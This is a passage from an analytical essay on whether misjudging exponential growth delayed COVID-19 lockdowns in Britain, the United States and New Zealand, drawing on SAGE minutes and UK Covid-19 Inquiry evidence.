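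SAGE also wrote on 18 March that British cases were growing at broadly the same exponential rate as Italy's. Italian cases had been doubling about every three days before the lockdown there. By mid-March they were doubling every five to six days, but only because of strict measures that Britain had not taken.

The hospital data that eventually settled the question were poor until then. On 18 March, SAGE had a figure of 87 intensive care cases nationwide. Jombart, Jit and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID-19 ICU demand in England*, counted 163 patients in critical care in England alone on 17 March, although they included high-dependency beds. They estimated a doubling time of about seven days, with an interval of 4 to 40 days. The epidemic would grow elevenfold in two weeks if it doubled every four days, but by only about a quarter if it doubled every 40.

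Some scientists revised their estimates of the doubling time before SAGE did. Peston (2020) writes in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?* that the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, a member of SAGE, gave him a new baseline of 4.3 days on 17 March. Peston was still surprised ten days later when the minister Michael Gove announced that cases were doubling every three to four days.

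### What ministers and officials understood

Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, gave the clearest testimony that people in government misjudged exponential growth. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the numbers reported around 12 March, 590 cases and ten deaths, seemed small, and that people were "really not able to conceptualise" how quickly exponential growth would make them very large. His description closely matches exponential growth bias.

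Whitty's statement is still weak evidence of how much the bias mattered. He made it more than three years later, when everyone knew how the epidemic had gone, and he was one of the advisers whose estimate of the doubling time had been too long. A minister in mid-March who used SAGE's five-day doubling time and calculated correctly would have expected the 590 cases to become about 4,100 in two weeks. With a three-day doubling time, the figure would have been about 15,000. Even a minister who was good at mathematics would therefore have experienced most of the surprise that Whitty describes.

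Vallance's recollection of the doubling time conflicts with SAGE's minutes. In a letter to the Inquiry, posted on the blog julesandjames (2023), the climate scientist James Annan quotes Vallance telling a House of Commons committee in July 2020 that the advice changed because the doubling time "was seen to be down to three days instead of six or seven days". Annan also quotes similar statements that Vallance made to the Inquiry about 13 to 16 March. But SAGE's minutes of 16 March give a doubling time of five to six days, and Vallance said on television that day that the epidemic would double "every 5 days or so". Annan suggests that Vallance mixed up two weekends, since the modellers did not record a shorter figure until 20 March.

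Annan seems right about the doubling time but goes too far in arguing that SAGE was not calling for urgent action from 16 March. SAGE asked that day for additional measures "as soon as possible", which was an urgent request, though it did not ask for a lockdown.

The change of 16 March probably had more to do with the size of the epidemic than with its speed. If new infections double every five and a half days, the running total is about eight times the daily number, so SAGE's 16 March estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 infections a day implies a total of 40,000 to 80,000. SAGE's estimate of 10 March was 5,000 to 10,000. If that was a running total, six days of growth at SAGE's own rate would only have doubled it. On that reading, SAGE had raised its estimate of the epidemic's size to about four times what growth alone would explain, without changing its estimate of the growth rate.

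### Scarce tests and old data

Scarce testing is the strongest of the alternative explanations for the delay. On 18 March, Britain could test about 6,000 people a day, and the necessary chemicals were in short supply worldwide. SAGE thought at the time that 5,000 to 10,000 people a day were catching the virus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that limited testing and surveillance kept decision makers from seeing how far the virus was spreading undetected. It adds that by 13 March the true number of cases was clearly several times higher than earlier estimates.

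Old data account for much of that gap. Data that are five to seven days old understate the epidemic by a factor of three to five if cases double every three days, but by a factor of only 2 to 2.6 if cases double every five days. The modellers corrected for the reporting lag on 13 March, but they kept the slow growth rate, so their correction would still have been too small.

Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the Inquiry found that the policy of containing the virus had failed by 12 March, but that scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. According to Pym, Whitty also did not want Britain to be the first country to give up containment.

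### An influenza plan and a second peak

The influenza plan shaped what the government prepared for. Hallett blames flawed pandemic planning for a test and trace system that could not cope, and she found that none of the four governments had planned for a lockdown. Ministers had also relied on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. These failures help explain the lack of urgency in February better than any error about growth does, because someone who believes a good plan is in place may see a doubling time of three to five days and not be alarmed.

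The scientists also doubted that stopping the epidemic would do lasting good. On 2 March, SPI-M-O expected that reducing contact between people would flatten the peak but probably not greatly reduce the share of people who fell ill. On 13 March, SAGE agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Anyone who believes this has a reason to hold back strict measures, even with a perfect forecast of the first peak.

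Sources disagree about how far this belief delayed action. A joint House of Commons inquiry, quoted in natb's *While You Were Away, Prime Minister*, called the early strategy a "fatalistic approach" that amounted in practice to accepting herd immunity through infection. Freedman (2020), in *Where the science went wrong*, uses the SAGE minutes to argue that Britain was slow because of scientific caution rather than a strategy of herd immunity. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Freedman is explaining the motive and the inquiry is describing the effect.

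The prediction of a second peak was correct, but it did not justify waiting. Even if a country only postpones an epidemic, it gains time to expand testing and develop treatments, and Britain began vaccinating in December. The strategy of letting the virus spread at a controlled pace also depended on slow growth. Pellis and colleagues told SAGE that at the rate they had measured, a controlled build-up of herd immunity was "almost impossible". Underestimating growth therefore made this strategy, which was another reason for delay, seem more feasible than it was.

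### Compliance and cost

On 10 March, SAGE doubted that the public would comply with strict measures for long, and advised balancing measures with a large effect in theory against those that people could keep up. But on 13 March, it noted that the evidence that people tire of quarantine was "not strong" and that difficulty in maintaining behaviour was no reason to delay. On 16 March, it agreed to base its advice on the needs of the health service and on modelling rather than on limited evidence about compliance. The doubts may have contributed to the late start, but doubts among the scientists can't explain the further week of delay after 16 March.

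*SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), from the day of the lockdown, reports that the number of people passing through London's transport hubs had fallen by 80% to 90% over the weekend, but the number in the city's parks had trebled.

The role of economic cost in the delay is harder to assess, because SAGE advised on science and left ministers to weigh the costs. In its meetings from 10 to 18 March, SAGE did not give the economy as a reason to wait. On 23 March, it asked for research into how the economic damage from the measures might harm people's health. Hallett found that the governments had not seriously examined the economic effects of a lockdown beforehand, but ministers could still have feared those effects and delayed for that reason.

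### How much misjudged growth adds

Hallett places the responsibility on all four governments. In her view, a lockdown had become unavoidable by mid-March, but "it was through their own acts and omissions that they had no choice". She rejects the idea that ministers were simply carrying out scientific advice, and says their repeated claim to be following the science gave a false impression. She praises the quality of SAGE's advice, but notes that the government never gave SAGE clear objectives. Her praise seems generous, given that SAGE's estimate of the doubling time was wrong in the weeks that mattered most.

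Misjudged growth explains little about February beyond what the other causes do. The scientists had a good estimate of the doubling time, but they were advising the government to improve surveillance and plan for influenza. If ministers had a poor sense of exponential growth, a few foreign outbreaks may have seemed less urgent to them, which may have held back preparations for testing and a possible lockdown. Whitty's testimony makes this plausible. But the assurances that Britain was ready would have had the same effect on people who understood growth well.

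Underestimating growth mattered more in March, but the error came mostly from the scientists' estimate of the growth rate, not from ministers' intuition. Between 10 and 16 March, the wrong doubling time made a two-week projection 3.6 times too low, which was about as serious as the fourfold underestimate of the epidemic's size. Ministers acted on the day that SAGE asked for more distancing, so any bias of their own could have caused little further delay that week.

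The wrong doubling time probably did the most harm between 16 and 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cited a modelled estimate that the delay caused about 23,000 deaths in England. Hallett also thinks that if the advisory measures of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. On 18 March, SAGE advised closing schools nationally, but said further measures would be needed only if compliance with the existing ones was low. In a week, an unchecked epidemic grows 2.6-fold if it doubles every five days and fivefold if it doubles every three, so the officials who chose to wait that week underestimated the risk by about half.

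## The British government in the second wave of 2020

British ministers delayed again in the autumn of 2020, although they had watched an epidemic double every few days and testing and surveillance had improved a great deal. If they had acted late in March because they did not grasp exponential growth, that experience should have led them to act sooner the second time. Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, calls the repeated failings "inexcusable". She points out that scientists had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic, and that each government had ample warning that infections would go on rising into the winter.

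### What Johnson knew by September

Johnson expected the second wave. Around the end of July, he told Whitty and Vallance on WhatsApp that it was "completely obvious we are about to be hit by a second wave", citing Spain, France and his memory of March. A month later he wrote that they had seen the wave coming for miles. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 07 December 2023* (2023) quotes both messages. Johnson wrote them at the time, so they are better evidence of what he believed than his recollections three years later.

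On 17 September 2020, *Fifty seventh SAGE meeting on Covid 19* put the reproduction number, R, between 1.1 and 1.4 and warned that hospital admissions could overwhelm the health service if the government did nothing. By 21 September, SAGE thought that new infections might be doubling in as little as seven days, according to *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020).

These figures imply quite different rates of growth. Pagel (2020), in *Covid tiers, circuit breakers, restrictions amid rising cases*, equated an R of 1.3 with a doubling time of about two weeks. By the same conversion, an R of 1.1 means doubling every 39 days and an R of 1.4 every 11 days, while doubling every seven days would require an R of about 1.7. Estimates of R rest on older data, which may explain why they implied slower growth. A minister who remembered only the R range of 1.1 to 1.4 would have thought there was more time than one who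 remembered the seven-day doubling time.

### The case for a two-week lockdown

SAGE's minutes of 21 September list five measures to consider for immediate introduction. The first is a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections back to a low level. The others are working from home, a ban on visiting other households, closing bars, restaurants, gyms and hairdressers, and moving university teaching online. SAGE had high confidence that no single measure was likely to bring R below 1. A paper it endorsed that day, *Summary of the effectiveness and harms of different non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), warned of "catastrophic consequences" if the government did not act, because over 90% of the population could still catch the virus.

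A circuit breaker replaces two weeks of growth with two weeks of decline. If infections fall as fast as they had been rising, they end the fortnight where they were two weeks before it began, and the epidemic is 28 days behind where it would otherwise have been. A SAGE paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published as evidence also estimates a delay of about 28 days or more, if the rules are as strict as those of late May and people follow them as closely as they did then. The paper describes the evidence on such measures as weak.

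A delay of 28 days leaves a quarter as many infections as there would have been if they had been doubling every two weeks, or a sixteenth if they had been doubling every week. Afterwards, growth resumes unless something else holds R below 1. Pagel wanted a circuit breaker at once, followed by enough restrictions and contact tracing to keep R below 1. According to minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the government's modelling committee saw extra value in a two-week lockdown over half-term, when schools would be closed anyway, but said that stronger measures would be needed earlier to stem the exponential growth.

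### From the rule of six to the November lockdown

The government had already announced the "rule of six" on 9 September, which limited most gatherings to six people. On 17 September Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, suggested a two-week circuit breaker that would close bars and restaurants but keep schools open. Johnson asked how it differed from a national lockdown, and "what if it doesn't work". Vallance replied that the lesson was to go fast and a bit harder than seemed necessary.

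On 20 September Johnson met scientists with opposing views, including Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Angela McLean, a government science adviser, later called that month the "worst moment of the pandemic", according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*. She did not remember Johnson saying anything in response to the call for a circuit breaker. Johnson said he listened with great care and wanted to hear the arguments against a lockdown because he expected to have to impose one.

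Two days later Johnson announced a 10 pm curfew for pubs and restaurants and advised people to work from home. According to the paper he had chosen these measures from, most of them were unlikely to bring R below 1. In October he again chose measures that his advisers expected to fall short, this time a tier system that sorted areas of England into three levels of restriction. On 11 October, the day before he announced it, Vallance told ministers that even the standard rules of the top tier were highly unlikely to bring R below 1. SAGE's September minutes became public only on the day of the announcement. Critics then accused the government of ignoring its advisers, as Civil Service World's *Ministers accused of 'ignoring own advisers' after rejecting SAGE call* reports.

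Pagel estimated that by 15 October infections were doubling about every two weeks. The early measures may well have slowed the epidemic, but they did not stop it. On 25 October an official recorded Johnson as saying that he would not be "stampeded" into a national lockdown yet. Three days later his Covid taskforce told him that the situation was still getting worse, and at the end of the month he agreed to a lockdown. It began on 5 November, and schools stayed open.

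England's second lockdown began 45 days after SAGE listed a circuit breaker among the measures to consider. Infections were growing more slowly than in March, which gave ministers far more time to act, but they waited long enough to lose that advantage. An epidemic that doubles every two weeks grows about ninefold in 45 days, compared with fivefold in the last week before the March lockdown if infections were doubling every three days.

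The slower pace also made it easier to misjudge the growth without noticing. Over two weeks, a straight-line projection of this epidemic is only about 14% too low. Over 45 days, it gives a little more than a threefold rise, about a third of the true one. A prime minister who looked at the figures every week or two would have had few sharp surprises to warn him.

### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

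The other three UK governments had much the same scientific advice. Hallett found that Scotland avoided a national lockdown that autumn by imposing strict local measures quickly, so cases there grew much more gradually. This partly vindicates Johnson's preference for local restrictions. The approach was workable, but England's restrictions were too late and too weak.

Scotland also had an easier start. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, England lifted most of its restrictions on 4 July despite advice that this was high-risk, while the other three governments reopened more gradually. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, credits the gradual reopening as well as the local measures, Cobham reports in *Covid inquiry latest*. But Wales had also reopened gradually, and it had the highest age-standardised death rate of the four nations between August and December, so gradual reopening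 was not enough to keep deaths low.

The Welsh government did choose a short lockdown, which it called a firebreak. According to *Covid Inquiry* (Owl, 2025), a blog post that reproduces part of the Inquiry's summary, ministers received clear advice on 5 October that R was above 1 and that hospitals could run out of capacity. They did not ask for modelling of a firebreak until 11 October, and it began on 23 October. In the 18 days after the advice, infections would have grown about 2.4-fold if they doubled every two weeks. The wait had some benefit, since the firebreak coincided with half-term. The BBC's *Delayed action before 2020 Christmas lockdown 'inexcusable'* reports that Mark Drakeford, first minister at the time, maintains that his government "acted in the best way that we were able".

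In Northern Ireland, scientists advised a six-week intervention, and ministers agreed to four weeks. They then extended it by a week, let it lapse for a week and brought it back for two. Cases rose by 25% around the week of the lapse. The Inquiry blames political division for this, and its account gives no sign that ministers disagreed about how fast the virus was spreading.

### Why Johnson refused

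Johnson told the Inquiry that he did not order a circuit breaker mainly because the virus was spread unevenly. Parts of the country had hardly any cases, and he saw no sense in closing restaurants in Devon and Cornwall because of an outbreak in the West Midlands. He said people in areas with few cases would ask why they were being locked down when the disease "is not circulating in my community". He also thought that the virus might stay "in abeyance for a long time" in those areas.

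This may contain a growth error. If infections double every two weeks everywhere, an area with a tenth as many as another is just over three doublings, or about six and a half weeks, behind it. Pagel aligned the English regions by the week each first passed 20 cases per 100,000 people and found that they were following similar paths. Johnson agreed completely when the Inquiry's lawyer suggested that the virus had eventually spread everywhere, so every area would have ended up in the top tier.

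Johnson had some scientific support at the time. He recalled Whitty telling the Cabinet on 20 October that infections were flat in some parts of the country, rising slowly in others and rising fast in the rest, and that a regional approach was still justified. Pagel, citing SAGE, put R at 1.2 or more everywhere five days earlier. Both accounts could be true, since a region with growing infections can contain towns where they are flat. But Whitty's remark came more than a week after Johnson chose the tier system, so it can't have been a reason for the choice.

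Johnson also objected that a circuit breaker might have to be repeated. SAGE had recognised this risk, and Johnson had no vaccine and no date for one. He added that lockdowns fall hardest on the poorest people. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, usually wanted stricter rules than his colleagues, but he too opposed a circuit breaker. Johnson said the pressure for one had not seemed especially strong, though he allowed that this "may have been my mistake". SAGE had offered a shortlist rather than a single demand, but it had also stated with high confidence that faster and stricter measures would prevent more deaths.

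None of these arguments depends on expecting the epidemic to stay small. On 21 September, Johnson told ministers that the spring had shown the consequences of deciding too late. He told the Inquiry that in March the government had misjudged where it was on the curve, whereas in the autumn "we could see where it was going". On one of the last papers before the November lockdown he wrote, partly in capitals, that he wanted serious economic analysis. Vallance's diary quotes him as saying that he really didn't want another national lockdown.

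The most likely explanation is that Johnson understood the growth, gave great weight to the harm that stopping it would cause, and hoped that less restrictive measures would be enough. If so, his mistake was mainly to overestimate how well those measures would work. He told the Inquiry that the programme had a good chance of working, since infections were starting to fall by 22 November. But England had been in lockdown for 17 days by then, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of the curfew or the tiers.

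### Alpha, Christmas and the third lockdown

England reopened on 2 December, within days of scientists identifying Alpha, a more transmissible variant that had emerged in Kent during the autumn. A new variant can grow exponentially for weeks without raising the total number of infections. In a hypothetical case where an older strain causes 10,000 infections a day and halves every two weeks under lockdown, while a new one starts at 500 a day and doubles every ten days, total daily infections would fall for about three weeks before starting to rise.

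| Days | Older strain | New variant | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 500 | 10,500 |
| 14 | 5,000 | 1,320 | 6,320 |
| 28 | 2,500 | 3,480 | 5,980 |
| 42 | 1,250 | 9,190 | 10,440 |

The lockdown appears to be a clear success for two weeks, and then the total barely moves for two more. Someone who correctly extrapolated the exponential trend in the total would still forecast a shrinking epidemic. Johnson remembered Hancock telling him that the numbers seemed to be coming under control, and Johnson found it "unbelievably depressing" when Alpha arrived.

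Sources disagree about whether ministers should have foreseen the Alpha variant. Hallett calls the emergence of a more transmissible variant "entirely foreseeable". A report published in evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argues that a September circuit breaker and an earlier, stricter lockdown would probably have slowed Alpha's spread and saved lives, but that nobody could have known this in the autumn. Hallett's point concerns the general risk of such a variant, which was a good reason to keep infections low but did not make Alpha itself predictable.

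By mid-December cases were visibly rising fast, so hidden growth no longer excused delay. All four governments still kept their plans to relax the rules over Christmas until 19 December. Vallance's diary records Johnson citing his backbenchers' views that month. Johnson denied that they had influenced him and said he had raised their views to test the advice. On 4 January 2021 the Cabinet agreed to another lockdown, this time with schools closed, over the objections of the education secretary. Johnson said he had fought "in my heart and head" to keep them open, because the poorest children suffer most when schools close.

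### Knowing the curve and feeling it

A person can know the doubling time and still feel no urgency while few people are ill. On this view, Johnson could have explained the curve in September and still reacted as if it were flat. The autumn would then tell us little about exponential growth bias, because the bias lies in intuition, which learning the arithmetic may not change. Whitty's remark that people could not "conceptualise" how fast small numbers would grow fits this view better than it fits ignorance. The timing does too, since Johnson resisted a lockdown on 25 October and accepted one within a week, as the figures worsened.

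Johnson had more reason than most to feel the danger. He had been in intensive care with COVID-19 in the spring, and told the Inquiry that he knew from then on what an appalling disease it was. He could also be impatient when case counts were still low. On 13 August he wrote that the "overriding message" should be tougher enforcement and bigger fines, which he hoped would make stricter measures unnecessary. He seems to have felt some urgency but preferred measures that would not close businesses. That same month, however, his government was subsidising restaurant meals through the Eat Out to Help Out scheme. He said he had thought the risk small, and nobody had shown him scientific advice on it.

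We would expect a government to wait until hospitals are filling up whether it was reluctant to accept the harm from restrictions or didn't feel the urgency, so we can't tell which was the reason from the dates of its decisions. As in the spring, a forecast written down at the time could help us tell, but Johnson does not seem to have left one.

The autumn decisions therefore weaken the simplest claim about growth bias, that a better grasp of the numbers would have brought quicker action. They are weaker evidence about March, when SAGE's doubling time was wrong and Johnson had not yet seen a wave. The bias may still have affected the autumn decisions through voters. Even a prime minister who fully understood that Devon was a few doublings behind the West Midlands would have had to justify closing restaurants to people who saw almost no cases around them.

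## The United States and New Zealand: responses to small case counts

Johnson could see how far the virus had spread by the autumn of 2020, but governments that faced it in February and March had only a few confirmed cases and had to decide what those meant. On 26 February, President Trump spoke of 15 American cases as a problem nearly solved. On 23 March, New Zealand's government announced a lockdown with 102 cases and no deaths. The two governments differed in what they could see of the spread and what they could still do about it, so their responses alone don't show that one understood exponential growth and the other did not.

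### Fifteen cases

Trump told reporters that the number of US cases would fall "close to zero" within days. According to the White House (2020) transcript of the press conference, he expected the list of patients to shrink to five and then to one or two because "we take them off the list" as they recover. He was counting known patients who were still ill, and that number falls if doctors find no new ones. He also left out 45 infected Americans whom the government had brought home from Wuhan and from a cruise ship in Japan.

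This forecast was wrong because it treated the 15 detected cases as the size of the epidemic, not because of exponential growth bias. Alex Azar, the health secretary, said at the same press conference that the country had detected only one new case in two weeks. Extending that series, either exponentially or in a straight line, would have given about 16 cases two weeks later. By then the count had passed 1,000.

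By a rough calculation, there were about 4,000 infections in the United States on the day Trump spoke if they were doubling every three days, and about 10,000 if they were doubling every five. Fetzer and colleagues' counts imply about 430 reported cases on 8 March. Davis and colleagues estimate that the country had detected 9 in every 1,000 infections by then, which implies about 48,000 infections, and the earlier figures are worked back from that total. The 90% interval around the detection rate is so wide that, even with three-day doubling, the number on the day Trump spoke could be anywhere from 1,000 to 34,000.

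Other methods also point to a large hidden epidemic. Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, simulated transmission and concluded that, over a month, health services may have detected fewer than 10% of the symptomatic infections caught inside the country. Silverman, Hupert and Washburne (2020), in *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2*, used doctor visits for flu-like illness that was not flu to estimate more than 8.7 million new infections in the three weeks from 8 March, assuming that a third of infected people sought care.

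### Five hundred tests

The early rules reserved tests for travellers and contacts of known cases, so laboratories found almost no cases among other people. Officials could then take the absence of other cases as a sign that the virus was not spreading locally, even though few other people had been tested.

A reporter told Trump that the government had tested fewer than 500 people while other countries had tested tens of thousands. He replied that "we're testing everybody that we need to test" and finding very little problem. New Zealand had tested more than 7,400 people by the morning of 23 March, according to SunLive, a local news site, which was about a thousand times as many per person, though nearly four weeks later. Only 1.4% of New Zealand's tests were positive, compared with 20–25% in the United States in early March. The higher US rate suggests that laboratories there were testing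 mainly the people most likely to be infected and missing many others.

Trump's advisers shared some of his confidence. Azar said that containment had been working and that the immediate risk to the public was low. Anne Schuchat, deputy head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), credited containment with the low number of cases. But both expected more cases. The day before, the CDC had called the spread of the virus inevitable. Trump said he didn't think it was. When he claimed that his officials had said only that things could get worse, Azar corrected him: "They said it will be worse."

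One of Trump's arguments resembles a misjudgement of growth. He compared the 15 COVID-19 patients with the 25,000 to 69,000 Americans who, he said, die of flu each year. Comparing an early case count with a full year's deaths is reassuring only if the new epidemic stays small. When a reporter pointed out that the new disease seemed to kill 2–3% of patients, against 0.1% for flu, he said he was not worried because the country was ready.

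It is hard to know how much of this he believed. Share prices had fallen sharply that week, he was running for re-election, and he told the reporters that he did not want to see panic. Three weeks later he told the journalist Bob Woodward, in a recorded interview, that he had wanted to play the virus down. The transcript therefore records what Americans heard from their president but is poor evidence of what he expected to happen.

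### The Bay Area and New York

The federal government issued no national stay-at-home order, which left the decision to states and localities. *Estimating the undetected emergence of COVID-19 in the US* (Javan, Fox and Meyers, 2023) estimates the probability that a county already had an undetected epidemic, based on its reported cases and how the virus spreads. For counties that had reported a single case by 16 March, the average probability was 71%, with an interval of 52% to 83%. The calculation is retrospective and uses reproduction numbers that nobody had for each county at the time. Even so, it shows why having only one reported case was a poor reason to delay action.

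Seven health authorities around San Francisco announced a joint stay-at-home order on 16 March, when the area they covered had about 260 confirmed cases among nearly seven million people. New York's governor announced a statewide order on 20 March, when the state had about 7,000 cases. By the time the order took effect on the evening of 22 March, the state had about 15,000, though wider testing probably caused part of that increase. New York had around ten times as many known cases per person when it announced its order as the Bay Area had when it announced its own.

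The Bay Area issued its stay-at-home order a week before New Zealand did, with about twice as many known cases per person as New Zealand had when it acted. Its health officers had heard the same president and worked under the same national testing rules as officials in New York, which acted later. The timing of action therefore differed within the United States as well as between it and New Zealand, and national leaders' intuitions alone can't explain the difference.

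### New Zealand's advice, 20 to 23 March

New Zealand confirmed its first case on 28 February, and the New Zealand Ministry of Health (2020) then rated the overall public health risk as high. Azar had rated the immediate risk to Americans as low when the United States had more cases. His rating described how likely an American was to be exposed to the virus that week, and the ministry's also covered what would happen if it spread.

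According to *Part 5* of the Office of the Auditor-General's later review of the response, New Zealand officials ran simulation exercises and commissioned modelling from early March, which showed that hospitals would not cope if the virus spread in the community. In mid-March, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern abandoned the aim of "flattening the curve", which accepts that the virus will spread, and aimed to stop it instead. On 19 March the government closed the border to almost everyone except citizens and permanent residents.

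The next day, New Zealand's ministers received a short government paper, *COVID-19 Current State, Trajectories and Interventions* (2020). Its four signatories included the director-general of health and the prime minister's chief science adviser, Juliet Gerrard. They did not know whether the virus was spreading in the community. They had seen no seriously ill patients, but noted that pneumonia generally develops two to three weeks after infection. They also cited international advice that there might be nine undetected cases for every known one, and warned that the country could "suddenly face an exponential rise".

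The officials proposed a rule of "least regrets" for deciding under that much uncertainty, which meant that ministers should act sooner if in doubt, because acting late would mean tighter restrictions. The officials attached a scale of four alert levels, each with a trigger and a set of measures. Ardern published the scale on 21 March.

| Level | Trigger in the officials' scale | Main measures | In force from | Reported cases |
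|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sporadic imported cases | Contact tracing, quarantine, no large gatherings | – | – |
| 2 | More imported cases, or an isolated cluster | Less travel, high-risk people at home | 21 March | 52 |
| 3 | Community transmission, or several clusters | Schools and public venues closed | 23 March | 102 |
| 4 | Sustained and intensive transmission | Everyone at home, only essential businesses open | 25 March | about 200 |

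New Zealand officials at first advised staying at Level 2 for up to 30 days, but it lasted only two. By 22 March, health officials were investigating seven cases with no history of overseas travel, and seven infections were linked to one conference in Queenstown. On 23 March the Cabinet considered a paper from the Office of the Prime Minister, *COVID-19* (2020), which recommended moving to Level 3 at once and described Level 4 as inevitable. Ministers agreed to move to Level 4 within 48 hours, the time officials needed to settle the legal powers and decide which services were essential.

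RNZ's *Covid-19* (2020) reports that the opposition later saw a contradiction between the officials' recommendation of Level 2 for up to a month and the government's decision to lock the country down within days. But the same officials had wanted the public to know that stricter measures would follow any sign of community transmission. Two of the 102 cases had no known source, and the Cabinet took this as a sign of community transmission.

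### The same doubling time as Britain

New Zealand's ministers were told that cases would double every five days once the virus was spreading in the community. SAGE was using about the same figure in Britain in mid-March, and it was probably too long in both countries. New Zealand's early action therefore did not come from a more accurate estimate of the growth rate.

New Zealand officials assumed that cases would double every five days, as they had elsewhere, without waiting to see this in their own counts. Cases had risen from 52 to 102 in two days, but most were travellers returning home, and doctors had just received more freedom to order tests. The Office of the Prime Minister acknowledged that a five-day doubling would be "difficult to discern" among a few, mostly imported cases.

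If nine infections were missed for each one found, New Zealand's 102 cases meant about 1,000 infections. If infections doubled every five days, they would reach four million, most of the population, in about two months. Hospitals were in no immediate danger, but the country had reason to hurry because contact tracers could still hope to follow 1,000 infections, and in two weeks there would be 7,000.

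The Cabinet paper also acknowledged that Level 3 would do "real harm", that people would lose jobs and businesses, and that the country could not sustain Level 4 for long. Ardern argued that acting early would make the lockdown shorter. British advisers in mid-March had thought that suppressing the virus would only bring a second peak, so they saw less benefit in an early lockdown. New Zealand, a small country with a closed border, could hope to eliminate the virus, and ministers have less reason to delay a lockdown they expect to be short.

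### Italy, the models and the alert levels

The example of other countries seems to have been the most important substitute for intuition. In *Prime Minister* (2020), the text of her speech on 23 March, Ardern said, "We currently have 102 cases. But so did Italy once." Italy had reached that number about a month earlier, and hundreds of Italians were now dying every day. Listeners didn't have to calculate the growth themselves, because the comparison with Italy showed them where New Zealand could be in about a month. The Swiss students in Schonger and Sele's experiment had also judged growth better when they thought in terms of time.

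Gerrard told the NZ Herald that it "could have been very different" if New Zealanders hadn't been watching Italy on television. She thought the government had acted just in time, and that the public would not have consented any earlier. This is one adviser's recollection, but it fits the Cabinet paper, which presented Italy and Iran as warnings and Singapore and Taiwan as models. Britain was watching Italy too, but SAGE kept estimating how many weeks behind Italy Britain was and planned to use those weeks, while New Zealand's ministers saw the same gap as a shrinking opportunity to act.

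Modelling had a similar role in New Zealand and Britain. On 23 March, New Zealand's Cabinet saw a projection of up to tens of thousands of deaths without strict measures, and Ardern used it in her speech. British ministers had known since February that up to 80% of the population could be infected in the reasonable worst case. Such projections can justify a lockdown at almost any date, so governments have to decide the timing on other grounds.

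Alert levels set in advance could in principle commit a government to act before it sees any harm, but how early it acts depends on the signal it chooses. On 10 March SAGE planned to introduce its measures once 100 to 300 people had needed intensive care, which patients typically reach about two weeks after infection. At a five-day doubling time, the epidemic grows sevenfold in that time. New Zealand's trigger for Level 3 was any spread in the community, which a country that tests widely can detect from a handful of cases.

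But two days after publishing the alert scale, ministers went beyond it to order the lockdown. The published trigger for Level 4 was sustained and intensive transmission, and nobody claimed that two unexplained cases amounted to that. The Cabinet paper used a looser list of considerations, not all of which had to be met, and said only that the conditions for Level 4 "may be met now or will be over coming days". The scale probably helped more with the public, who could read what Level 4 would mean before it came. RNZ (2024) reports that a Royal Commission later called it a "world-leading and innovative communication and policy tool".

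The speed of New Zealand's response led to a legal error. A court ruled that the first nine days of the lockdown were justified but unlawful, because officials had not issued the order needed to give it legal force. The same Royal Commission found that the New Zealand government had not been well prepared. On 26 February, Trump had boasted of a Johns Hopkins study that ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness.

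New Zealand moved down to Level 3 on 28 April and to Level 1 on 8 June, when people could resume their activities without restriction. By then 22 people had died there, about four per million, while the United States had passed 100,000 deaths, about 300 per million. New Zealand's first outbreak had ended, but small ones followed in August 2020 and February 2021. In its second report, in 2026, the Royal Commission agreed that the early elimination strategy had saved lives but found the country's later move away from it "far from smooth", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Covid response broadly effective but some flaws, inquiry finds*.

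### Taiwan's rules after SARS

Taiwan acted before it had any local growth to measure. After the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a disease caused by a related and deadlier coronavirus, it created a national command centre for epidemics and gave it legal powers in advance. On 31 December 2019, officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan for symptoms, three weeks before Taiwan confirmed its first case. They were responding to reports of an unexplained pneumonia in a city with direct flights to Taiwan. They could act without estimating a doubling time because they remembered SARS and had an organisation whose job was to assume the worst. By mid-2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths among nearly 24 million people, without a national lockdown.

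### How far the comparison goes

The largest problem with comparing Trump and Ardern is that he spoke on 26 February and she spoke on 23 March, and most of the events in Italy that New Zealand learned from happened between those dates. New Zealand had no confirmed cases on the day of Trump's remark, so nobody knows how its government would have responded to 15. *Tino Rangatiratanga and Well-being*, a paper on Māori responses to the pandemic, notes that the country's isolation and late first case gave it time to prepare and the chance to copy other countries' responses.

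Being an island helped New Zealand because it closed its border while there were few infections inside it. Britain is also an island but did not do this. Trump had restricted travel from China, but when a reporter asked on 26 February about restricting travel from Italy and South Korea, he said it was not the right time. Low population density explains less of New Zealand's success, because Taiwan is more than thirty times as densely populated and had fewer deaths per person in 2020.

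There is also a problem of reverse causation, which *Early intervention is the key to success in COVID-19 control* raises about all such comparisons. The severity of the first outbreak can shape the policy as well as the other way round. New Zealand could attempt elimination because it had perhaps 1,000 infections. On 23 March the United States probably had hundreds of thousands at the very least, and a national lockdown that day would have reduced deaths without any prospect of ending the epidemic in seven weeks. (How many deaths earlier action might have prevented is a separate calculation.)

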